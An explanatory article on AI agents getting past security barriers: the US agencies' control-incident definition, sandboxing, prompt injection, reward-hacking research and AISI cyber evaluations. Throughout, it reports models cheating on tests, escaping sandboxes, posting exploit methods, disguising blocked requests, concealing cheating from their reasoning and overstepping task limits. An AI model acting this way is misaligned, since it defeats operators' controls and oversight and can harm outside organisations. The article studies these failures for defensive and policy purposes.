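# AI agents that get past security barriers, and how developers and governments have responded

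## What counts as an AI agent getting past a security barrier

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take actions towards a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to write and test programs, search the web, handle correspondence and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Because an agent acts on real systems, its operator (the person or organisation running it) sets limits on it. These limits, or barriers, can be technical controls, such as a blocked internet connection, or stated rules, such as an instruction to leave a certain database alone. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had got past such barriers and entered computer systems belonging to others without being told to.

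Cases where criminals direct agents to attack companies, or where attackers trick other people's agents into working for them, don't count here. In October 2026, three US government agencies published a definition that separates agents acting without instruction from agents acting on an attacker's orders. Applying this definition takes some knowledge of how an agent works and what normally contains it.

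### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, carries out the actions that text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

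The harness is therefore a natural place for limits, since it can refuse a tool call or ask a person to approve it. The model is informed of many limits only through text. Bolin explains that in Codex, the prompt includes a message describing which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask permission. The sandbox described in that message applies only to the tool that runs commands, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. So the rules a model reads are separate from the controls that would stop it, and an agent may be under one without the other.

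Human approval is a weak control in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that users approved about 93% of its programming agent's permission requests. An automated replacement for user approval caught roughly 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviours before they took effect. Anthropic concluded that neither people nor models supervise reliably enough alone, and put most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can access.

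### Sandboxes, credentials and ways past them

This is usually done with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems and the internet. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* divides the job into filesystem isolation, which confines the agent to certain folders, and network isolation, which confines it to approved servers. Each depends on the other, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret key it found, and an agent with unrestricted access to files could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

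Operators often limit an agent's network access with an allowlist, which blocks every address not on the list. A permitted address can still allow more than the operator intended. Anthropic learned of a flaw that let hidden instructions in a file make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own address, which was on the allowlist. The company now considers each allowlist entry to grant access to every function the agent can reach at that address.

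A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. An agent that comes across one can use it to enter the system as if it were the rightful user, without any technical attack. Anthropic's guidance on secure deployment suggests placing credentials outside the boundary that contains the agent, so that they stay protected if something goes wrong inside it.

An agent can get out of a sandbox through a misconfiguration or a defect in the software itself. A misconfiguration is a human error in setting up a system that leaves open what should be closed, such as a forgotten route from a test network to the internet. A zero-day is a weakness that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone exploits it, so no fix exists yet. OpenAI (2026) reported an incident in which its models used a zero-day to gain internet access from a test environment that gave them no direct access.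 Exploiting a zero-day takes considerable skill, while going through a misconfiguration may take none. The operator may also have had no way of knowing about a zero-day.

Sandboxes matter most in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, because laboratories run these tests with some safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks or carrying them out. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the same incident that it had disabled certain safeguards for the evaluation. It did this so that the results would reflect maximum capability, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A model that refuses to attack anything scores badly, and its score does not show what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government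 body that tests advanced models, disabled some safeguards in its own July 2026 tests for the same purpose, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. This is a sound way to measure capability, but it means that containment depends more on the sandbox while the agent is working on attacks.

### The definition of a control incident

The October definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where others write "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to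 an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the older term, so "SI" doesn't indicate how intelligent a system is.

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them either to define the intended task scope, meaning which actions and systems the task was to include, or to ensure human oversight. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the operator's organisation.

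An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because an attacker's order counts as an instruction even if the operator would have strongly objected to it. The agencies have not yet set a threshold for "significant", and they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent finds a working password for a server outside its task and a monitor halts it before it logs in, that is a near-miss. A test network left open to the internet for a week would probably also count, even if no agent used the opening, because the definition requires only a risk, not an attempt.

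The agencies compare all this with an older legal term, "incident". Under the *Definitions* section of the U.S. Code (2020) that governs federal information security, an occurrence can count as an incident in two ways. It may endanger, or be about to endanger, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or the systems that handle it, without any lawful authority for doing so. Or it may break the law or an organisation's rules on security or acceptable use, or pose an imminent threat of doing so. Integrity, confidentiality and availability mean, roughly, that data are unaltered, private and accessible to those who need them. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

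An event can meet both definitions, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But a control incident need not involve a computer attack. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority. The definitions may overlap more than the contrast between source and target suggests, because an agent that breaks its operator's security policy also seems to fit the second half of the statutory definition. An imminent threat that has not yet led to harm is already an incident under the statute, but is classed as a near-miss when it involves an agent.

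### Four cases and a harder one

In an invented example, a wholesaler has an agent that writes a weekly stock report. The agent runs in a sandbox, and it may read one warehouse database and fetch software from one approved server. Its instructions forbid it to use anything else.

*The agent breaks a working barrier.* One week some figures are missing. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the approved server, uses it to reach the rest of the firm's network and copies the figures from the accounts department. This is clearly a control incident, because nobody directed the agent to do it and it defeated a control meant to keep it to its task. It is also a cybersecurity incident, because the accounts are no longer confidential.

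*The agent oversteps its task through a barrier left open by mistake.* Suppose a technician forgot to close the connection to the accounts server, which needs no password, and the agent connects and copies the figures. This meets the definition even though the agent did not have to break in, because its instructions confined it to the warehouse database and the agencies expressly include exploiting a misconfiguration among their examples. The firm may be inclined to blame the technician, whose mistake let the agent reach the accounts, but reading them was still outside the agent's task.

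*A person directs the agent to attack.* A manager orders the agent to break into a rival's server and copy its price list, and the agent does so. This is a cybersecurity incident for the rival but not a control incident, because the operator gave the order. It would still not be a control incident if the order came from a criminal who had stolen access to the agent, since he would be an adversarial source. However, direction applies only to particular actions. If the agent went on from the rival's server to a bank that the manager had never mentioned, that step could still be uninstructed.

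Careless users are harder to classify. Anthropic's classification of risks includes people who ask an agent to get round a check they find annoying under "user misuse". Such a person is not an adversary and, in a product with many customers, may not be the operator either. The agencies' list of definitions does not settle this, because it does not define "operator". Misuse can also become a security matter for the company that hosts the model. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor classed it as a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve.

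*An attacker hijacks the agent.* The agent reads a supplier's web page to check delivery dates. An attacker has hidden text in the page telling any AI agent to send its customer list to a certain address, and the agent sends it. Planting hidden instructions in material an agent reads is called prompt injection. In a footnote, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, along with those of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. They write that neither prompt injection nor a backdoor is "the primary cause" of a control incident. Because they write "primary", an agent that obeyed the hidden text and then switched off its own monitoring, on no one's orders, might still have caused one.

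The last two cases can overlap. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked routine but contained a request to send out credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The colleague gave the instruction, but the researcher, playing the attacker, had written it. The definition doesn't depend on which of them counts as the instructor, since a real attack of this sort would have an adversarial source either way.

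It is much harder to judge whether an agent has broken an implicit rule. Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to cut the monthly cost of its servers and gives it administrator access. The agent finds that the most expensive service is the one that records the agent's own actions, and turns it off. No instruction mentioned that service. The request, read literally, covers the act, and the agent had permission to use every tool involved. Yet most people would say that the firm kept those records so that somebody could check them, and that the agent should have known this. Eurasia Review makes the general point that permission to use a tool is not permission for every use of it. Anthropic has observed that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

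The word "implicit" probably brings this case within the definition, as a compromise of a control that ensured human oversight. The word "uninstructed" does little to decide the matter, because operators use agents to avoid spelling out each step, and if every unstated step counts as uninstructed, so does most of what an agent does. The decision depends on what the operator had implicitly ruled out and whether the breach was significant. Often the operator will judge this itself, after the event. It has reason to call the act a fair reading of the request if it wants to avoid reporting an incident, or a breach if it is embarrassed by its own vague instructions. Telling the agent clearly what its task includes, as the agencies recommend, reduces such disputes but cannot anticipate all of them.

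### The objection over hijacked agents

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and say the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The sharpest disagreement is over what this definition leaves out. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it excludes hijacked and backdoored agents and that the document is not addressed to the organisations they harm. Ariel Parnes works for Mitiga, a security firm with an interest in the subject, but the objection does not depend on that. The wholesaler's customers lost their data to an agent that did something its owner never wanted, so to them it is an agent failure regardless of who wrote the hidden text.

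Google scanned an archive of the public web and found 32% more malicious hidden instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The figure counts instructions, not successful hijackings, and neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran a similar search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Another security firm, Zscaler, found a fake documentation page that told programming agents to buy a worthless licence. It ran its own agent against the page with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The attacker's text was the same for all 26, so the difference in outcome came from the models. This suggests that a hijacking reveals something about the model as well as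 the attacker.

The agencies base the exclusion on the distinction between source and target, but their footnote does not argue for it. NIST had drawn a similar distinction months earlier. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated incidents in which AI is attacked from those in which it causes harm through misuse or malfunction. They put prompt injection in the first group and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend) in the second, and planned separate guidance for each. There is a practical case for this. After a hijacking, investigators need to find the attacker, the planted text and any other agent that has read it. When an agent has acted on its own, there may be no attacker, and investigators have to look at the model's training, the agent's task and other agents built on the same model.

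However, responders may not know at first which kind of event they are dealing with. Anthropic notes that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An organisation may have to finish much of its investigation before it can tell whether the guidance on control incidents applies. The distinction is therefore more useful for explaining an event than for deciding what to do in its first hours. A count of control incidents will also leave out much of the harm that agents do.

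It suits the agencies' main audience better than it suits Parnes's victims. A laboratory testing an unreleased model in a sandbox mainly needs to know what the model does when nobody is attacking it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". For hijacked agents, NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. The plan has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

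## Early cases of models cheating on tests, 2024 to spring 2026

Researchers had watched models cheat on tests well before any agent broke into another company's systems. In these cases, nobody had told the model to break a rule, and no attacker had planted instructions. The usual explanation is that the training that makes models good at finishing tasks also rewards them for finishing by cheating.

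### How training rewards shortcuts

Developers teach models to write programs and use tools largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of action that scored well more likely. The grader is often a simple program that checks, for instance, whether code passes a set of tests. If the model comes across a way to pass the tests without fixing the code, the grader gives it the same score as a real fix, and training makes that behavior more likely. This is called reward hacking, though some researchers call it specification gaming.

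Getting past a barrier can earn a reward in the same way. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models that later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a weakness in the setup, used it to reach the hidden copy and submitted that copy as its own work. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, through an interface that offered no way to set the time. It searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. Both agents received a reward. This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs.

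The second of these tasks was impossible as set. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. Tests can have the same defect. In the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Persistence makes the problem worse. Developers value it because an agent that stops at the first obstacle is of little use for long tasks, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept trying. It also concedes that acceptable shortcuts are hard to separate from forbidden ones in training, since developers sometimes want a model to find a hidden shortcut.

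*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models to test whether this kind of training raises the rate of cheating. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning. The researchers put the models in eight settings, such as a sales job in which the model could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The second model cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with much of the training being in programming.

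Some of that increase may come from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to such tricks.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to repair faulty programs, and a repair that passes the tests earns one point. The agent can do the work honestly, which succeeds with chance p. It can also copy the answer from a folder that its instructions put off limits, which succeeds with chance q. A monitor catches the copying with chance d, and the laboratory then deducts c points. On average the honest route earns p and the shortcut earns q − dc, so reward favours the shortcut when

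q − dc > p

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of making the repair honestly (p = 0.05) and a 40% chance of succeeding by copying (q = 0.40). The monitor catches one copying attempt in ten (d = 0.1), and the penalty is one point (c = 1). Copying then scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 on average, against 0.05 for honest work. For honest work to score higher, the laboratory would have to catch more than 35% of copying attempts, raise the penalty above 3.5 points, or improve the agent's repair skills until p exceeds 0.30.

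If the task is broken and no honest repair can pass, p = 0 however skilled the model is. Reward then favours any shortcut with q greater than dc, which here means any shortcut that works more than one time in ten. Without a monitor, it favours any shortcut that ever works.

Stopping to report the fault also earns nothing unless the laboratory rewards it, and with these figures the reward would have to exceed 0.30. But if an agent could collect that reward on every task, it would also do better to report a fault in the hard but solvable task, where honest work earns only 0.05. The laboratory would have to limit the reward to broken tasks, and it often doesn't know which tasks are broken until someone checks.

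The inequality describes what training rewards, so the agent need not calculate anything. It does have to try the shortcut at least once before training can strengthen it. The value of d can also change. If the laboratory penalises only the attempts that its monitor catches, the ones it misses keep earning points. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't see.

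The penalty c also includes only what the laboratory chooses to deduct, so harm to an outside company doesn't affect the score unless someone adds it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold in *What went wrong* that models consider the consequences of their actions only if developers train them to. The example omits that training, although it can discourage the shortcut. It also treats each task separately, while the practical worry is about habits that carry over into work where no grader awards points. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests either.

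### Three early reports

In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a report on its tests of a new series of models, described a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A bug had stopped the vulnerable system from starting. In one attempt, a version of o1-preview without its final safety training failed to connect, scanned the test network and found that a misconfiguration had left open the interface that controlled the test machines. It briefly tried to repair the exercise, then used the interface to start a new copy of the vulnerable system that printed the flag.

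OpenAI called this benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw elements of "power seeking", because when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach it. Both descriptions seem fair. A competent technician would restart a broken machine, but would probably ask before using an interface that nobody had offered. The barrier the model passed was also not one that OpenAI relied on for security.

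OpenAI remarks that most of the solutions its models found in these exercises were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple technique where they had planned for an advanced one. These shortcuts were mostly harmless. The full o1 model followed in December 2024, and its system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes the same large-scale reinforcement learning. This time OpenAI did not observe the reward hacking on security tasks that it had seen with o1-preview, so such training evidently does not always produce the behaviour.

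More systematic evidence came in 2025. Palisade Research published a study of models cheating at chess, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider a demonstration in a single toy setting. METR reported on realistic programming and AI-research tasks, mainly with OpenAI's o3. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, and occurred in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that looked up the correct answer, already computed by the scoring system, and disabled part of the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly.

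METR then checked whether o3 had misunderstood what its users wanted. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable. METR also added various instructions to one task and ran it 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognised that scenario as contrived.

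People who took METR's tests could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a way comparable to the models. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions some used them.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional cybersecurity skills. In one exercise, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape a sandbox that could reach only a few approved services, and to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several obscure but public websites.

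The model had been instructed to leave the sandbox and send the email, though accounts of this episode often focus on the email. Under the definition that US agencies published in October, only the posting could count as an uninstructed action. The posting was arguably also the more serious lapse, since it gave anyone who came across those pages a working method of getting past a security control.

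Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then worked out its own answer, reasoning that its submission should not look too accurate. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Anthropic's programming agent, and the company found none with the final version.

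These earlier versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Anthropic's previous leading model, but they posed a greater risk. The company attributes this to their greater capability, which let them do more damage when something went wrong and encouraged staff to give them more access with less supervision. Anthropic's routine tests had not revealed how serious the problem was, because they could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends that policymakers consider not only what criminals might ask of such a model, but also what it will do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

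### Cheating across the leading models

These reports described what researchers had noticed in particular models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later compared models more directly, using its own cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. The tasks required the models to hack, but only within stated limits, and no prompt encouraged them to cheat. A second AI model reviewed the record of each run and may have missed some cases of cheating, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

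All five models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The attempts ranged from searching the internet for a solution to attacking the system on which the model was running.

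AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it cheated. It infers that the details of training matter a good deal, including the training meant to make models behave well. This is more encouraging than if more capable models cheated more often, although a more capable model can do more harm with each attempt. In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

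When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

### Excessive persistence or disregard for limits

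Two explanations fit much of this evidence. One is that agents are too persistent, so when every permitted approach has failed, they try forbidden ones. The other is that they have learned to give rules little weight whenever a shortcut looks more promising. If the problem is persistence, developers should repair broken tasks and reward agents for stopping, but if it is disregard for rules, they should train agents to respect a limit even when ignoring it would work.

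An experiment could test whether agents cheat because they are too persistent or because they disregard limits. Researchers would give an agent a solvable and a broken version of the same task, each with and without permission to stop and report failure, and state the limits plainly every time. If persistence is the cause, most of the cheating should occur in the broken version after honest attempts have failed, and most of it should disappear when the agent is allowed to stop. An agent that disregards limits would also cheat in the solvable version, sometimes before making any honest attempt, and permission to stop would make little difference.

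Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They gave models impossible tasks in three settings and told the models what to do if they could not solve one. Cheating fell sharply in the models from OpenAI and xAI, as the persistence explanation predicts. In the others it stayed about the same or rose slightly. The effect also varied by setting. When one of several data-entry tasks had no description, permission to skip it brought cheating below 3% in every model except xAI's Grok, where it fell to 7%. Permission to give up worked less well in programming tasks with a faulty test.

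The same researchers also tried forbidding the specific trick possible in each setting. This reduced cheating in every model except one that already rarely cheated. It nearly eliminated false sales but had less effect on the programming tasks. Operators can seldom identify the trick in advance, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. METR's more general instructions to o3 had almost no effect, which is hard to explain by persistence alone.

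The individual cases divide in a similar way. The broken exercise in 2024 and AISI's unsolvable task look like persistence. The posting by Claude Mythos Preview does not, because the model had already left the sandbox and sent its message, and had no obstacle left to overcome. In another incident Anthropic describes, a safety check blocked an earlier version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get the request through by disguising it. Impossible tasks seem to account for a large part of the cheating, but some models also break limits they have correctly identified, and permission to give up on a task would not prevent that.

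### The objection to words such as "escape"

Words such as "cheat" and "escape" suggest that a model knows it is doing wrong or wants to be free. In ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, Jane McCallion objects that AI has no consciousness, agency or will. McCallion argues that the agents in the breaches disclosed in summer 2026 were doing what their developers had directed them to do, and that one company's supposed escape resulted from a misconfiguration. On this view, the dramatic language distracts from the ordinary duty to set up and check a test environment properly.

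The objection to the word "escape" is right. Claude Mythos Preview left its sandbox because a simulated user told it to. The sandbox was also separate from the computers that ran the model, and Anthropic states that the episode does not show the model fully escaping containment. The company is fairly confident that the model's misconduct in general came from trying to finish assigned tasks by unwanted means, and it found no sign of a hidden goal. AISI also uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

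METR told o3 not to cheat, and nobody told Claude Mythos Preview to publish its method, so the claim that the agents only did as directed is much less convincing. Operators have to guard against actions that fall outside their instructions, whether or not the model has a will.

When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during such episodes, it often found patterns associated with rule violation and concealment, even where the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. This suggests that the model represented its actions as breaking rules, but not that it wanted to be free of its limits.

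METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents in use inside such companies may well have had both the "ability and motive" for a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without anyone knowing. The cases up to April 2026 don't establish such a motive, because they show models breaking rules during tasks that people had given them rather than continuing to run without anyone's knowledge.

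## Growing cyber ability and attacks run with AI agents, November 2025 to November 2026

From late 2025, successive tests showed agents getting better at breaking into computers, which raises the harm they can do when they ignore a limit. Spies and criminals also used agents in attacks during this period. These attacks don't count as control incidents, because a person directed them, but they give some evidence of what agents can do against real networks.

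### Task length as a measure of ability

A model's score on a set of hacking tasks depends on how hard the tasks are, so scores from different sets are difficult to compare. Researchers address this by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a fixed success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need, which is used only to measure difficulty. The model may take much more or much less time.

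AISI explains its version of the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Each model is tested on narrow tasks that require it to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. To measure task length, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

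To see how fast the horizon grows, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/T)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which means it grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Starting from 16 minutes, two years of growth would give a horizon of about two hours at the slower rate and just over nine hours at the faster one. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and does not offer it as a forecast.

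The February estimate is based on few models, so AISI checked whether any one of them was responsible for it. Leaving out a single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill, and got 4.2 months. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend.

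Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by more than AISI could measure. A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail too often, and these two rarely failed. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

AISI could calculate horizons for them only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit keeps results comparable across models but understates what a model can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. The doubling times are therefore good evidence that ability was rising fast up to early 2026, but they are a poor measure of how capable the newest models are.

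### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion usually involves many steps across several machines. To test whether models can manage this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can carry out a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

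In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets researchers compare models that never finish, but steps differ in difficulty, and a model that has completed two-thirds of them may be unable to finish the rest.

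In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is more capable than the earlier one. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network and never finished.

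The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that Anthropic had given the newer version to its partners. An organisation preparing for a model by name could therefore have been preparing for a weaker version.

These ranges had no defenders watching for an intruder and no defensive software, and they did not penalize a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The tests also began with the model already having access to the network. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

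The lack of alarms on a range matters especially because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A failed attempt on a range uses only computing time, but on a monitored network it might alert the defenders and end the attack.

Some sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their observation that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it does not make the model less capable. It means that at least two companies had models with that level of cyber ability by May.

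### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to running cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in practice. A hardened target is one whose owner has closed unnecessary openings and strengthened the rest.

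OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out two conditions for "Critical", and a model has to meet only one of them. The first is that it can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both levels allow for automation, but "Critical" requires more originality or a much wider range of well-protected targets.

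OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model in September 2026, based on automated benchmarks and expert judgement. The conditions for that classification require a lot of judgement because they don't define how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" target must be. No one can safely test whether a model can break into many critical systems that people are using, either.

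Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, provided some outside evidence in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber tests use current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Success on the challenges Irregular rates as easy rose from 14% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol did as well on medium challenges as on easy ones, which suggests that the ratings are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Still, Astra's gains on ordinary products are better evidence about real attacks than gains on a test range with planted weaknesses would be.

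### The hardened range of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range much closer to OpenAI's second condition. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the machines and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through these protections. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and left them to work out how.

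According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The time in that headline is for the fastest run.

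The models' methods impressed AISI more than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by finding and following a route the designers had planned.

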